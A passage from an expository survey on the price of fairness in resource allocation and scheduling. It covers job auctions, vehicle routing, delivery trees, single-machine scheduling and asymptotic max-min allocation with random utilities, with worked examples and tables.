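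The price of fairness also fell as companies joined in the other two scenarios with unequal costs, except that it was slightly lower at 25 companies than at 50. Ye and colleagues attribute the decline to the larger choice of bids. Another cause is that 250 jobs can't be divided equally among 100 companies. The most even distribution gives 50 companies three jobs each and the other 50 two each. Because the second stage selects the cheapest such distribution, the cheap companies get the third job wherever possible. The cheap companies then do 150 jobs and the expensive ones 100, which lowers the average cost to 34 euros per job and the price of fairness to 13.3%.

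With 500 companies, this effect would reduce the price of fairness to zero. At most 250 companies could get a job, so at least half would have no work under any allocation. Giving all the jobs to the cheap half would not make the distribution any less even.

This effect doesn't occur in the series with 50 to 500 jobs, because every number of jobs there is a multiple of 50. In the series with more companies, the average number of jobs per company falls from 10 to 2.5 as the number of companies rises from 25 to 100, so the results can't show what would happen if jobs and companies grew together.

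Worst-case bounds for chores keep growing with the number of players because a job may cost one player almost nothing and another a great deal. In these simulations, every bid is between 30 and 60 euros, so the fair total is at most twice the cheapest total, whatever the number of companies.

### Equal numbers of jobs and equal work

The companies in these experiments bid at random, so the results don't show how real companies might respond to the rule. If the terminals guarantee every company a share of the jobs, a company that raises its bids risks losing less work than it would if only the lowest bids won. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that bidders may misreport their costs and leave designing an auction that discourages this to later research.

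Companies that get the same number of jobs also don't necessarily benefit equally. In the calculation with five jobs per company, an expensive company receives about 200 euros and a cheap one about 150. The expensive company may not make more profit if its costs are higher, but the terminals have no information about those costs.

*Workload Equity in Vehicle Routing* (Matl, Hartl and Vidal, 2018) suggests that the cost of fairness can depend heavily on whether work is measured by the number of jobs. The study considered delivery vehicles that serve customers from a central depot. It balanced their routes by distance, amount of goods carried and number of stops, and measured inequality with six formulas for each. The choice between distance, goods and stops affected the cost of balance much more than the choice of formula. Balancing distance conflicted with low cost more than balancing goods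 or stops did. Routes that were well balanced by one measure were often poorly balanced by another, so vehicles with equal numbers of jobs may still have very different amounts of work.

Matl and colleagues also compared small and large problems. They solved 40 problems with 20 customers and five vehicles exactly, and used a search method that doesn't guarantee optimal solutions for 70 problems with 30 to 200 customers and five to 50 vehicles. Balance raised the cost less in the larger problems, where nearly perfect balance was often possible at 5% to 10% above the lowest cost. They attribute this to the greater flexibility of large problems, much as Ye and colleagues explain the effect of extra jobs when costs are similar. But the larger problems had more customers and usually more vehicles, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of jobs from that of players.

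An almost perfectly fair solution can cost much less than a perfectly fair one. The table shows some solutions to a problem in which five vehicles share a fixed amount of goods.

| Total cost | Increase | Goods carried by each vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 6,654 | 0% | 279, 275, 239, 230, 93 |
| 6,761 | 1.6% | 257, 255, 247, 226, 131 |
| 6,922 | 4.0% | 257, 247, 231, 212, 169 |
| 7,580 | 13.9% | 227, 226, 223, 221, 219 |
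| 8,274 | 24.3% | 224, 223, 223, 223, 223 |

Raising the lightest vehicle load from 93 units to 169 adds 4% to the cost. The last step adds more than ten percentage points, although it changes no vehicle's load by more than four units. The lexicographic form of the egalitarian rule requires this step because it lowers the heaviest load from 227 to 224. A study that accepts nearly equal workloads can therefore report a much lower price of fairness than one that applies the strict rule.

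### Delivery rounds for two and three players

Hosseini, Narang and Wąs (2023), in *Fair Distribution of Delivery Orders*, measured work by distance and applied a strict egalitarian rule. Their players deliver orders from a central hub to addresses on a road network without loops (a tree). Each stretch of road between neighbouring addresses has a length of 1, and a player's workload is the length of road they cover, not counting the way back. The total is lowest when one player delivers everything, because no two players then cover the same road. The fair division makes the largest workload as small as possible and, among the divisions that do this, has the lowest total.

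In one example, seven addresses, a to g, need a delivery. Address a is next to the hub. Another road runs from the hub to b, where it splits into one branch to c and another through d, e and f to g. One player can make every delivery at a cost of 7. If two players share the work, one of them has to go to g, which costs 5, so the larger of their two costs is at least 5. One player can deliver to d, e, f and g for 5 and the other to a, b and c for 3. The total is 8 because both players use the road from the hub to b, and the ratio of the fair cost to the lowest cost is 8/7, or about 1.14.

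Hosseini and colleagues generated 1,000 random trees of each size, from 50 to 500 nodes in steps of 50, and calculated this ratio for two and three players. They also proved a tight worst-case limit. For n players and m addresses, the ratio is at most

n(m − n + 1)/m.

| Size of the tree | Two players, median | Two players, limit | Three players, median | Three players, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
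| 50 | 1.19 | 1.96 | 1.3 | 2.88 |
| 500 | 1.05 | 1.996 | 1.17 | 2.99 |

As the trees grew, the typical ratio fell while the limit rose towards the number of players. The worst case for two players is a long road from the hub that splits into two branches at the far end, with one address on each. With 50 addresses, one player could deliver everything at a cost of 50. The strict rule instead requires each player to serve one of the last two addresses, at a cost of 49 each. This reduces the largest cost by 1 but nearly doubles the total, from 50 to 98.

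Random trees rarely look like that. They usually have many branches, so two players can share them without driving along much of the same road. Distances in a random tree of this kind grow roughly with the square root of its size, so a tree with ten times as many addresses has typical routes only about three times as long. The shared road should therefore become a smaller part of the whole as the tree grows. The extra cost fell from 19% to 5% for two players and proportionally less for three, from 30% to 17%.

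The ratio was higher for three players than for two at both ends of the range, because each additional player has to drive out from the hub. To trace this effect, the researchers calculated the lowest total for every possible difference between the players' costs. With two players and trees of size 400, the total rose steeply when the second player began to take over deliveries, but reducing the difference from 250 to zero added little. With three players, the total also rose sharply when the third had to start work. Unlike in the example with five vehicles, the last steps towards equality raised the total only slightly.

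These trees are also simplified in that all stretches of road are equally long, every player has the same costs, and players can carry any number of orders. Hosseini and colleagues measured the ratio only for two and three players, so their results are much more informative about adding jobs than about adding players.

*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations* (Li, Motoki and Zhang, 2024) reports simulations with larger numbers of players, in which an organisation buys electricity for a group of users. Each user's utility is the value of the electricity they receive minus what they pay for it. Maximising total utility can direct most of the electricity to the households and businesses able to pay the most. A larger total purchase also makes every unit more expensive, so each user's consumption affects what the others pay. With 100 simulated groups of each size, the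 share of total utility lost to fairness increased with the number of users but stayed well below 100%.

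## Jobs competing for a shared machine: results from 2017 to 2026

In the delivery problems, a player's cost was the distance they travelled, regardless of when anyone else set out. On a shared machine, every job delays the jobs behind it. When two companies share a furnace, or two airlines share a runway, all the work gets done, but the players care about when their own work finishes. Researchers therefore have to convert completion times into utilities before they can calculate a price of fairness, and the price depends on the conversion they choose.

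### Filling an hour of machine time

When machine time is limited, some jobs may not run at all. Nicosia and colleagues studied this problem in a 2017 journal paper. Players share a limited resource, such as machine time, a budget or storage space, and each player has a list of indivisible items that each need a fixed amount of it. A player's utility is the amount of the resource that their selected items use, so the utilitarian optimum leaves as little of it unused as possible.

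Suppose the resource is one hour on a machine. Player A has a job that takes the full hour and another that takes one minute, while B has a single two-minute job. Running A's long job keeps the machine busy for the whole hour but leaves B with nothing. Under both max-min fairness and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the two short jobs run instead, and the machine is idle for 57 minutes. The loss is 95%, and it approaches 100% as the short jobs get shorter. No proportionally fair choice exists in this example.

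A loss this large requires a job that takes up nearly the whole hour. If A has six ten-minute jobs and B has two one-minute jobs, A only needs to give up one job to make room for both of B's. The machine then works for 52 minutes, a loss of 13%, and all three rules lead to this schedule.

Let α be the size of the largest item as a share of the resource. If the allocation leaves out no item that would still fit, the loss can't exceed α for any number of players, because any remaining item would fit in an idle share of size α. When all the jobs are small, the loss in this model therefore stays small however many players there are.

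For two players, Nicosia and colleagues calculated the worst-case loss more precisely, both when each player has their own items and when any item can go to either player.

| Largest item | Own items, max-min or Kalai-Smorodinsky | Own items, proportional fairness | Common list, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 88.9% | 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 75% | 50% | 60% |
| 66.7% | 50% | 50% | 33.3% |
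| 50% | 50% | 50% | 33.3% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 9.1% to 10% |

When α is at least two thirds, the limit under max-min fairness is 2 − 1/α for separate items and 2α − 1 for a common list. The loss can be large even when the worst-off player gains very little. Suppose the common list has jobs of 48, 12, 12, 1 and 1 minutes. One player can have the 48-minute job and the other a 12-minute job, which fills the hour. Max-min fairness instead gives each player a 12-minute job and a 1-minute job, so the worst-off player gains one minute while the machine sits idle for 34.

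With a common list, a proportionally fair allocation, if one exists, always has the largest possible total utility. The same is true of any symmetric problem, meaning one in which any two players could swap utilities. If one player had r > 1 times as much utility as another, swapping them would multiply one utility by r and the other by 1/r. These factors add up to more than 2, so the percentage gain would exceed the percentage loss, and the allocation would not be proportionally fair. All players must therefore have the same utility. Equal percentage changes are then equal absolute changes, so no other allocation can have a larger total.

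Nicosia and colleagues also bounded the loss under proportional fairness without assuming convexity or equal maxima. With n players, the definition of proportional fairness implies that no allocation can give anyone more than n times their fair utility. The largest total is therefore at most n times the fair total, so the loss is at most 1 − 1/n. This bound is tight, but it applies only to problems that have a proportionally fair solution. With two players, such a solution never has a smaller total than the max-min solution, but with more players it can, as it did in Wang's five-link network.

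### Savings instead of completion times

If every job will eventually run, each player's total machine time is the same in every schedule. *Price of Fairness in Two-Agent Single-Machine Scheduling Problems* (Agnetis, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measures a player's utility by the saving compared with their worst case. It considers only Pareto-optimal schedules, in which no player can do better without the other doing worse. For objectives such as the sum of a player's completion times, the worst case is usually waiting until the other player has finished everything.

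Suppose A has two one-hour jobs and wants to minimise the sum of their completion times. B has one ten-hour job and wants it finished as early as possible.

| Order | A's cost | B's cost | A's saving | B's saving | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B | 1 + 2 = 3 | 12 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| A, B, A | 1 + 12 = 13 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| B, A, A | 11 + 12 = 23 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Putting B's job in the middle gives both players half of their largest possible saving. This schedule is both the Kalai-Smorodinsky and the proportionally fair solution. The total saving falls from 20 to 11, so the price of fairness is 45%. The total cost rises from 15 to 24, an increase of 60%.

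Utility can also be defined as 1/cost, which rises as cost falls. With that definition, the proportionally fair schedule runs both of A's jobs first, and the price of fairness is zero. But this schedule gives A its best possible result and B its worst. Agnetis and colleagues show that if A has any number of one-hour jobs and B has a single job, a proportionally fair schedule under 1/cost must put B's job first or last, if such a schedule exists. They reject 1/cost for this reason. 1/cost changes a lot between low costs and very little between high ones, so A's improvement from 13 to 3 outweighs any delay to B.

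### Two players with several jobs

Agnetis and colleagues calculated the worst-case price of fairness for two players, where A minimises the sum of completion times and B minimises lateness after a due date. For example, an airport might have to fit a flight with a scheduled arrival time into another airline's sequence of landings. If B has several jobs, they can be treated as one block because only the last one to finish affects B's lateness.

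The price of fairness is at most two thirds under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and one half under proportional fairness, and both limits are tight. In the example with A's two one-hour jobs, the loss under proportional fairness rises from 45% to 49.5% if B's job takes 100 hours instead of ten.

In an example that comes close to two thirds, A has three jobs of 10, 10 and 10.1 hours, and B has a one-hour job that is already due. Each time B's job moves ahead of one of A's, A's job finishes an hour later and B's finishes about ten hours sooner.

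| A's jobs after B's | A's saving | B's saving | Total saving | Smaller share of own maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 10.1 | 12.1 | 33.6% |
| 2 | 1 | 20.1 | 21.1 | 33.3% |
| 3 | 0 | 30.1 | 30.1 | 0% |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule selects the schedule with one job after B's, because 33.6% is slightly more than 33.3%. That schedule loses 60% of the largest total saving. The schedule with two jobs after B's is almost as fair and would lose only 30%. If A's jobs took 100 hours each instead of ten, the loss would be about 66%.

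This problem arises because B's job can't go exactly in the middle of three jobs. The loss is at most 50% when A has an even number of jobs, and at most (m + 1)/(2m) when A has an odd number m of three or more. That limit is 66.7% for three jobs, 60% for five and 55.6% for nine, and it continues to fall towards 50% as m grows. (If B's job has a later due date, m counts only those of A's jobs that must run after B's for it to finish on time.) When A and B have one job each, either order leaves someone without a saving, so both are equally fair under the rule. Choosing the more efficient order then brings the price to zero.

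Agnetis and colleagues let the decision maker weight B's savings more or less than A's in the total. The two limits are the same for any positive weights. Unlike Kalai-Smorodinsky schedules, proportionally fair schedules don't always exist. For example, if A's jobs are all equally long and B's job is already due, a proportionally fair schedule exists only when A has an even number of jobs.

When both players minimise the sum of their completion times, the limit for proportional fairness is still one half. Agnetis and colleagues showed that the Kalai-Smorodinsky price is at least two thirds, because the problem includes cases in which B has a single job, but they did not determine its exact value. Fair schedules also become much harder to find. Suppose both players have jobs of 1, 2 and 3 hours. The total completion time is lowest when the two one-hour jobs run first, then the two-hour jobs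 and then the three-hour jobs. Within each pair, whoever goes second finishes later by the length of one job. The players' totals are equal if A goes first in the three-hour pair and B goes first in the other two. With jobs of 1, 2 and 4 hours, no choice of who goes first makes the totals equal, and no proportionally fair schedule exists. Deciding whether a list of jobs can be balanced in this way is the partition problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

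In *Analyzing the price of fairness in scheduling problems with two agents*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis of the price of fairness to cases where both players minimise the time their last job finishes, their total completion time (with or without weights for more important jobs), or their maximum lateness. For total completion time, they also designed an algorithm that produces a nearly fair schedule and analysed its price.

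These studies vary the number and length of the jobs but always have two players. There seem to be no comparable bounds for three or more players with several jobs each, apart from the general limit of 1 − 1/n for proportional fairness.

### One player for every job

Niu, Totschnig and Vetta (2022), in *Fair Algorithm Design*, treat each job as a separate player, so the number of players grows with the number of jobs. Each player's cost is the completion time of its job, and running the shortest jobs first minimizes the total cost. Niu and colleagues consider a rule fair if it ignores the players' personal characteristics, here the lengths of their jobs. Their fair rule runs the jobs in random order.

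Let D be the length of all n jobs together and dᵢ the length of job i. Every other job has an even chance of running before job i, so job i finishes on average at

(D + dᵢ)/2.

Adding this up over all players gives an expected total of (n + 1)D/2. The lowest possible total is at least D, because the last job can't finish before time D. The fair total is therefore at most (n + 1)/2 times the lowest total, and the ratio approaches this limit when one job is far longer than the rest.

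With nine one-minute jobs and one 1,000-minute job, the completion times add up to 1,054 minutes if the short jobs go first. In random order, they add up to about 5,550 minutes on average, or 5.3 times as much. The limit on this ratio is 5.5 for ten jobs and 50.5 for 100.

Random order hardly benefits the player with the long job, which finishes after 1,004.5 minutes on average, compared with 1,009 if it goes last. The short jobs finish after an average of 505 minutes, compared with five if they go first. Niu and colleagues therefore allow a small departure from fairness. They call a schedule ε-fair if nobody's expected completion time is more than a fraction ε longer than in random order. In this example, running the shortest jobs first is ε-fair for an ε of 0.5%.

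Their method for any list of jobs is to run the shortest ones in order of length until these have used up a share ε of the total time, and then to run the rest in random order. A job in the random part has to wait εD before that part begins, so on average it finishes at

εD + ((1 − ε)D + dᵢ)/2 = ((1 + ε)D + dᵢ)/2,

which is less than 1 + ε times its average in random order. The total cost is then at most

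1/(4ε) + 1 + ε/4

times the lowest possible cost, for any number of jobs.

| Allowed delay | Limit on the cost ratio | Ratio reached in the worst known example |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26.0 | 25.5 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 25% | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The limit no longer grows with the number of players, but it can still be high. With an allowed delay of 5%, it is lower than the limit for random order only if there are more than 11 jobs. With an allowed delay of 1%, it is lower only if there are more than 51. Niu and colleagues also extended the method to several identical machines, with the same limit.

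Their worst example is sensitive to the exact allowance. One version has 1,000 one-minute jobs and one 9,000-minute job. With an allowance of 5%, the method runs 500 short jobs first and the rest in random order, at 5.4 times the lowest cost, compared with 9.8 times for purely random order. An allowance of 5.3% would permit the lowest-cost schedule, which runs all the short jobs first, because that order delays the long job by only 5.3% compared with random order.

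A lottery can do almost as well without raising the allowance. If the decision maker runs the shortest jobs first with 95% probability and uses a random order otherwise, nobody's expected completion time rises by more than 5%, and the expected cost is 1.4 times the lowest. The ratios in the last column of the table apply to methods that sort jobs into priority groups and randomise only within each group, so they don't rule out better results from lotteries like this one.

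If utility falls with completion time in the same way for everyone, the egalitarian rule, in its lexicographic max-min form, does not raise the total cost. The last job finishes at time D in any order. Putting the longest job last makes the second-to-last finish as early as possible, putting the next longest before it does the same for the third-to-last, and so on. The resulting schedule runs jobs from shortest to longest, which also minimizes the total cost. Random order can multiply that cost by (n + 1)/2 on the same list of jobs.

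### Players who lose value at different rates

The egalitarian rule can have a high price of fairness when some players lose more from waiting than others. *Scheduling with Time-Dependent Utilities* (Nicosia, Pacifici and Pferschy, 2026) gives each job its own utility function, which may fall in any way as the completion time increases. For instance, a company with a fashionable product may lose most of its revenue if production is late, while another may lose little.

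The loss can approach 100% with only two one-hour jobs. Suppose player 1's job is worth 101 if it finishes after one hour and 1 if it finishes after two, while player 2's job is worth 1 after one hour and nothing after two. Running player 1's job first gives a total of 101, but player 2 gets nothing. Max-min fairness requires running player 2's job first, which gives each player 1 and loses 98% of the total. The loss gets closer to 100% as the early value of player 1's job increases. Because of this result, Nicosia and colleagues did not pursue the price of fairness further.

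Normalisation removes the loss in their example. Running job 1 first then gives 1 and 0, and running job 2 first gives about 0.01 and 1, so the fair order has the larger total and the price of fairness is zero. But if the original numbers stand for revenue, the fair order still loses 99 units of revenue.

Nicosia and colleagues focused on finding fair schedules. Their algorithm works backwards from the time when all the jobs finish. It puts last the job that would be worth the most if it finished then, subtracts that job's length from the finishing time, and repeats this for the remaining jobs. This works because some job has to finish last whatever the order, and moving the others forward can't make them worse off. The number of steps grows with the square of the number of jobs, so twice as many jobs take about four times as long.

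A fair schedule is sometimes easier to find than the one with the largest total utility. In the table, "fast" means the running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and "hard" means the problem is strongly NP-hard.

| Problem | Max-min schedule | Largest total |
|---|---|---|
| Any utilities that fall with time | fast | hard |
| Utilities that fall at a constant rate | fast | fast |
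| Constant rate, jobs available from different times | hard | hard |
| Equally long jobs, available from different times | fast | fast |
| Constant rate, with a limit on missed due dates | fast | hard |

Nicosia and colleagues also studied the case where a new player arrives after the decision maker has drawn up a fair schedule. Finding the best place for the new job is fast if the lowest utility among the existing players must stay at its old level. It becomes NP-hard if each existing player must end up at least as well off as before, counting any compensation. These results cover the computational difficulty of rescheduling, but not how much total utility is lost as players join.

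### Machines as players

The machines can also be the players, with jobs as chores to divide among them. *Proportionally Fair Makespan Approximation* (2024) studies this case when each machine has its own processing time for each job, and measures efficiency by the makespan, the time when the last machine finishes, instead of by the sum of costs. If the decision maker can pay the machines' owners, proportionality increases the makespan by at most half, however many machines there are, and this limit is tight. Even with payments, envy-freeness can increase the makespan by a factor that grows at least as fast as log m/log log m for m machines.

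When jobs have fixed start and end times, a machine can't do two at once, so the decision maker may have to turn some away. *Fair Division Meets Scheduling* (2026) proves tight constant bounds on the share of value lost in this setting under EF1, a fairness rule that allows envy over a single item. For ordinary indivisible goods, the worst-case ratio under EF1 grows like √n, where n is the number of players.

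### A resource that arrives in instalments

Simulations in 2025 varied the number of players and the number of tasks. A resource such as machine time or research funding became available in a series of slots. Each player had tasks to complete in a fixed order, and each task had to fit into a single slot. A player's cost was the average slot number of their tasks, and the fair solution made the highest of these averages as low as possible.

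The table gives the extra cost of fairness for problems with two or three slots, as a percentage of the fair total. Each figure is an average over ten random problems.

| Players | Tasks per player | Unused resource carries over | Unused resource is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 1–5 | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| 2–3 | 10–30 | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| 10–15 | 1–5 | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| 10–15 | 10–30 | 3.5% | 3.7% |

Adding players roughly doubled the price of fairness when each had only a few tasks, but made little difference when each had many. With 15 to 20 slots and many tasks per player, however, the price rose from 2% or 3% for two or three players to between 11% and 14% for ten to 15. The computer solved none of the larger problems exactly within the five-minute limit, so those figures are less reliable.

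The method may also overstate the price of fairness. The program minimised the highest individual cost but did not then find the schedule with the lowest total cost among those that were equally fair. With many players, there may be many such schedules, and the program can return one whose total cost is higher than necessary.

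## Large random problems, 2026: conditions under which the loss vanishes

The price of fairness in very large groups can be derived mathematically if the utilities follow a known probability distribution, whereas simulations with 15 players can't settle it. Glazner and Leshem (2026), in *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities*, consider N players and K indivisible goods. Each player's utility for each good is drawn independently from the same distribution, and a player's utility for a set of goods is the sum of the utilities for each good.

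A 2026 paper proves that for many distributions of random problems, the price of max-min fairness tends to zero as the problem grows. This means that the probability of losing more than any given share of the total, such as 1%, tends to zero. The worst-case limit still tends to 1 as the number of players grows.

Operations researchers have long studied the case with one good per player, usually with costs instead of utilities. In the bottleneck assignment problem, n machines do one job each, and the aim is to make the highest of the n costs as low as possible. Pferschy (1996), in *The random linear bottleneck assignment problem*, proved that if the costs are random and bounded, the average highest cost approaches the bottom of the cost range as n grows. For 100 jobs with costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, this average lies between 0.05 and 0.18. Spivey, in *Asymptotic Moments of the Bottleneck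 Assignment Problem*, later found a formula that puts it at about 0.059. These studies covered the outcome for the worst-off player, but not how much worse the total becomes when the assignment is fair.

### One good for each player

Suppose three players share three goods, with these utilities.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Player 2 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Player 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

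The utilitarian optimum gives each good to whoever values it most. Player 1 gets goods 1 and 3, player 2 gets good 2, and player 3 gets nothing, for a total of 21. Max-min fairness gives good 1 to player 3, good 2 to player 2 and good 3 to player 1. The worst-off player then has 4, and the total falls to 17, a loss of 19%.

The problem can be drawn as a network, with a line between each player and every good worth at least t to that player. Everyone can have at least t exactly when the network contains a perfect matching, which is a set of lines that pairs each player with a different good.

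If there is a perfect matching, giving each player their matched good gives everyone at least t. Conversely, suppose that some allocation gives everyone at least t > 0. Then every player has at least one good, and since there are only N goods for N players, each has exactly one. These pairs form a perfect matching. In the example, a perfect matching exists at t = 4. At any higher level, good 3 has no line to any player, so the worst-off player can't get more than 4.

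With random utilities, each line is present with probability p = 1 − F(t), where F(t) is the probability that a utility is at most t. The lines are independent because the utilities are. Raising t lowers p, which leaves fewer lines in the network.

**Players and goods without lines.** A single player or good with no line rules out a perfect matching. For any one of them, the probability of having no line is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN). There are 2N players and goods altogether, so on average about 2Ne^(−pN) of them have no line. If

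p = (ln N + c)/N,

this average is 2e^(−c), which no longer depends on N.

Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved in the 1960s that in large random networks, this is practically the only obstacle. Others are possible, such as three players who have lines to only two goods between them, but they become negligible near this value of p. The probability of a perfect matching tends to

e^(−2e^(−c)).

As Spivey notes, Bollobás and Thomason proved a sharper result. If lines appear one at a time in random order, the line that connects the last isolated player or good almost always also completes a perfect matching.

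For 100 players, ln N/N is 4.6%. If each line has a 2.6% chance of being present, about 15 players and goods combined have no line on average, and a perfect matching is almost impossible. At 4.6%, the average falls to two, and the limiting formula gives a 14% chance of a perfect matching. At 7.6%, that chance rises to about 90%.

**The worst-off player's utility.** The highest level everyone can reach is therefore close to the t at which 1 − F(t) = ln N/N, or

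t = F⁻¹(1 − ln N/N).

With a utility this high, even the worst-off player gets one of their favourite goods, roughly their fifth-best out of 100 or fourteenth-best out of a million.

### From the worst-off player to the total

Let M be the worst-off player's utility under max-min fairness and S the largest possible total. Everyone has at least M, so the fair total is at least NM, and the price of fairness is at most

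1 − NM/S.

The largest total depends on the highest of N random utilities for each good. A single utility exceeds the typical highest value with probability about 1/N and exceeds M with probability about ln N/N. The loss vanishes if the ratio of these two levels approaches 1.

Utilities with an upper limit meet this condition because both levels approach the limit. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the worst-off of 100 players has a utility of about 0.941 by Spivey's formula. The highest of 100 utilities averages 100/101, or 0.990, so the price of fairness is at most about 5%. For 1,000 players, the upper bound is 0.7%.

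Exponential utilities have no upper limit. With a mean of 1, the probability that a utility exceeds t is e^(−t). Radio engineers use this distribution for the signal-to-noise ratio of a channel whose strength fluctuates at random. Setting e^(−t) = ln N/N gives the worst-off player about

ln N − ln ln N.

The highest of N exponential utilities averages the harmonic number

H(N) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

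When the N utilities are arranged in increasing order, the lowest averages 1/N, the next is higher by an average of 1/(N − 1), and so on up to the last gap, which averages 1. These averages sum to H(N), which is also the largest total utility per player when there is one good per player.

| Players | Worst-off player, approximate | Largest total per player | Approximate cap on the price |
|---|---|---|---|
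| 100 | 3.08 | 5.19 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 4.98 | 7.49 | 34% |
| 10,000 | 6.99 | 9.79 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 11.19 | 14.39 | 22% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 17.69 | 21.30 | 17% |

The cap tends to zero because the difference between the two middle columns grows only like ln ln N, while the columns grow like ln N. But it shrinks so slowly that it falls below 10% only with more than a billion billion players.

These percentages are approximate upper bounds on the price of fairness. The formula for the worst-off player becomes exact only as the number of players approaches infinity. For 100 players, the matching probability reaches one half at a level of about 2.87 instead of 3.08, which would raise the upper bound to 45%. For a million players, the same correction adds less than one percentage point.

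The price is lower than the cap because most players get more than the worst-off player. Exponential utilities that exceed t exceed it by an average of 1, however large t is. If the decision maker picks a max-min allocation without checking how far the utilities exceed the minimum, the average utility with 100 players is about 3.87 and the loss is about 25%. With a million players, the loss is about 16%. Choosing the most efficient max-min allocation would reduce the loss further.

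The utilitarian optimum is very unequal here, even though all players have the same prospects. Each player has a 1/N chance of valuing a given good most, so the probability of receiving none of the N goods is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37%. With a million players, max-min fairness would give at least 11 units to each of the roughly 370,000 players who would otherwise receive nothing, and the total would fall by less than a quarter.

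### Several goods for each player

Glazner and Leshem extend the result to K = LN goods, where L is a fixed whole number. Finding the exact max-min allocation is then NP-hard, but two bounds are enough to show that the loss vanishes.

The lower bound comes from splitting the goods into L groups of N and finding a perfect matching in each. If the probability of each line is slightly above ln N/N, all L matchings exist with probability tending to 1. Each player then gets L goods worth at least t each, so M is at least Lt. For the upper bound, the worst-off player can't have more than the average, so M is at most S/N. This is close to L times the level that a utility exceeds with probability 1/N. If the ratio of t to that level tends to 1, so does the ratio of the two bounds, and the price of fairness tends to zero.

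The conclusion holds for every max-min allocation, including the least efficient one, so the strong price of fairness vanishes too. For exponential utilities, L cancels out of the cap, and the percentages in the table apply to any fixed number of goods per player.

Besides bounded utilities, the result covers those with light tails, for which very high values are rare. Let V(y) be the level that a utility exceeds with probability e^(−y). Glazner and Leshem require that, for large y, multiplying y by a constant c multiplies V(y) by about c^θ, where θ ≥ 0 is fixed. For exponential utilities, V(y) = y and θ = 1. Raising the probability from 1/N to (ln N)/N reduces y from ln N to ln N − ln ln N. As N grows, this reduction becomes negligible relative to y, so the change in V(y) also becomes negligible relative to V(y).

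Pareto distributions have heavy tails and fail this test. A Pareto utility with tail index α exceeds a level of roughly p^(−1/α) with probability p, so the two levels differ by a factor of about (ln N)^(1/α), which grows without limit. With α = 3, the cap on the price rises from about 66% for 100 players to 70% for a million and eventually approaches 100%. A few very large utilities make up much of the best total, and an allocation that gives everyone a good near the top of their list may miss them. A cap of 100% doesn't prove that the loss is large, and Glazner and Leshem leave this case for future work. Their formula for the worst-off player still holds for Pareto utilities when K = N.

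The price result does not cover lognormal utilities either. The loss may still vanish for them, because the ratio of the two levels tends to 1, but only at sizes far beyond any practical problem. The ratio is about 0.53 for 100 players and 0.57 for a million.

Bistritz and Leshem (2017) used a similar matching argument for radio networks in *Asymptotically Optimal Resource Block Allocation With Limited Feedback*. Each user reports only a short list of their best channels, without saying how good they are. If the lists are slightly longer than (L + 1) ln K channels, there is almost certainly an allocation that gives every user L channels from their own list. In large networks, any such allocation is close to optimal for both the total data rate and the slowest user's rate. In simulations with 50 users and four channels per user, this method achieved more than 90% of the optimal average rate.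 The newer theorem applies to the max-min optimum itself and to a broader range of utilities.

### A fixed group with more and more goods

When the number of players is fixed and only the number of goods grows, matchings are unnecessary. The decision maker can give each good to whoever values it most, as the utilitarian optimum does. Each player is equally likely to win a given good, and how much the winner values it is independent of who wins. Over many goods, chance differences average out, and all players receive nearly the same total value.

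Let μ be the average of the highest of N utilities for one good. If each good goes to the player who values it most, each player's total is close to Kμ/N. The worst-off player under max-min fairness gets at least as much as the worst-off player in this allocation, and at most S/N, which is also close to Kμ/N. The price of fairness therefore tends to zero. The proof needs only a finite mean and variance, so it covers some heavy-tailed utilities, such as Pareto utilities with α = 3.

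Suppose two players share 1,000 goods, and their utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Giving each good to the player who values it more produces the largest total utility, about 667, because the higher of the two values averages two thirds. The gap between the players' totals averages about 18, which caps the price of fairness at 2.7%. With 100 goods, the cap is 8.5%. The actual loss is far smaller, because the decision maker can close the gap by moving goods that both players value almost equally. This lowers the total by only about 0.25 units on average, or 0.04% for 1,000 goods.

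Dickerson, Goldman and colleagues (2014) had already shown in *The Computational Rise and Fall of Fairness* that allocating goods this way almost always prevents envy when there are enough goods. In the example, each player values their own goods at about 333 in total and the other player's at about 167. An allocation that is both envy-free and utilitarian has a price of exactly zero.

Their theorem also allows the number of players, N, to grow, provided that the number of goods grows at least as fast as a sufficiently large multiple of N ln N. The logarithm is necessary because otherwise some players would win nothing. With L goods per player and a large N, the share of players who win nothing is about e^(−L), which is 5% for three goods per player and 0.7% for five. In a group of a million, five goods per player would still leave almost 7,000 players with nothing. When L is fixed, the max-min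 fair allocation must therefore differ from the utilitarian optimum, but the matching argument shows that the relative loss can still vanish.

### What the simulations measured

Glazner and Leshem checked their formulas on 1,000 random problems of each size. They measured the worst-off player's utility and bounds on it, but not the price of fairness.

With one good per player, the max-min value could be calculated exactly by testing thresholds for a perfect matching. For exponential utilities and two other distributions used for radio signals, the values approached the formula as N grew. With several goods per player, the lower bound from the L matchings and the upper bound from the largest total were each compared with the level predicted by the theory.

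They also calculated the ratio of those two levels for much larger N, which requires no simulation. For unbounded utilities, they describe its approach to 1 as "remarkably slow". For exponential utilities, the ratio is 0.67 for 100 players and 0.81 for a million. The simulated bounds can therefore agree well with their formulas but still be far apart, so the theory gives only limited information about the price in a group of realistic size.

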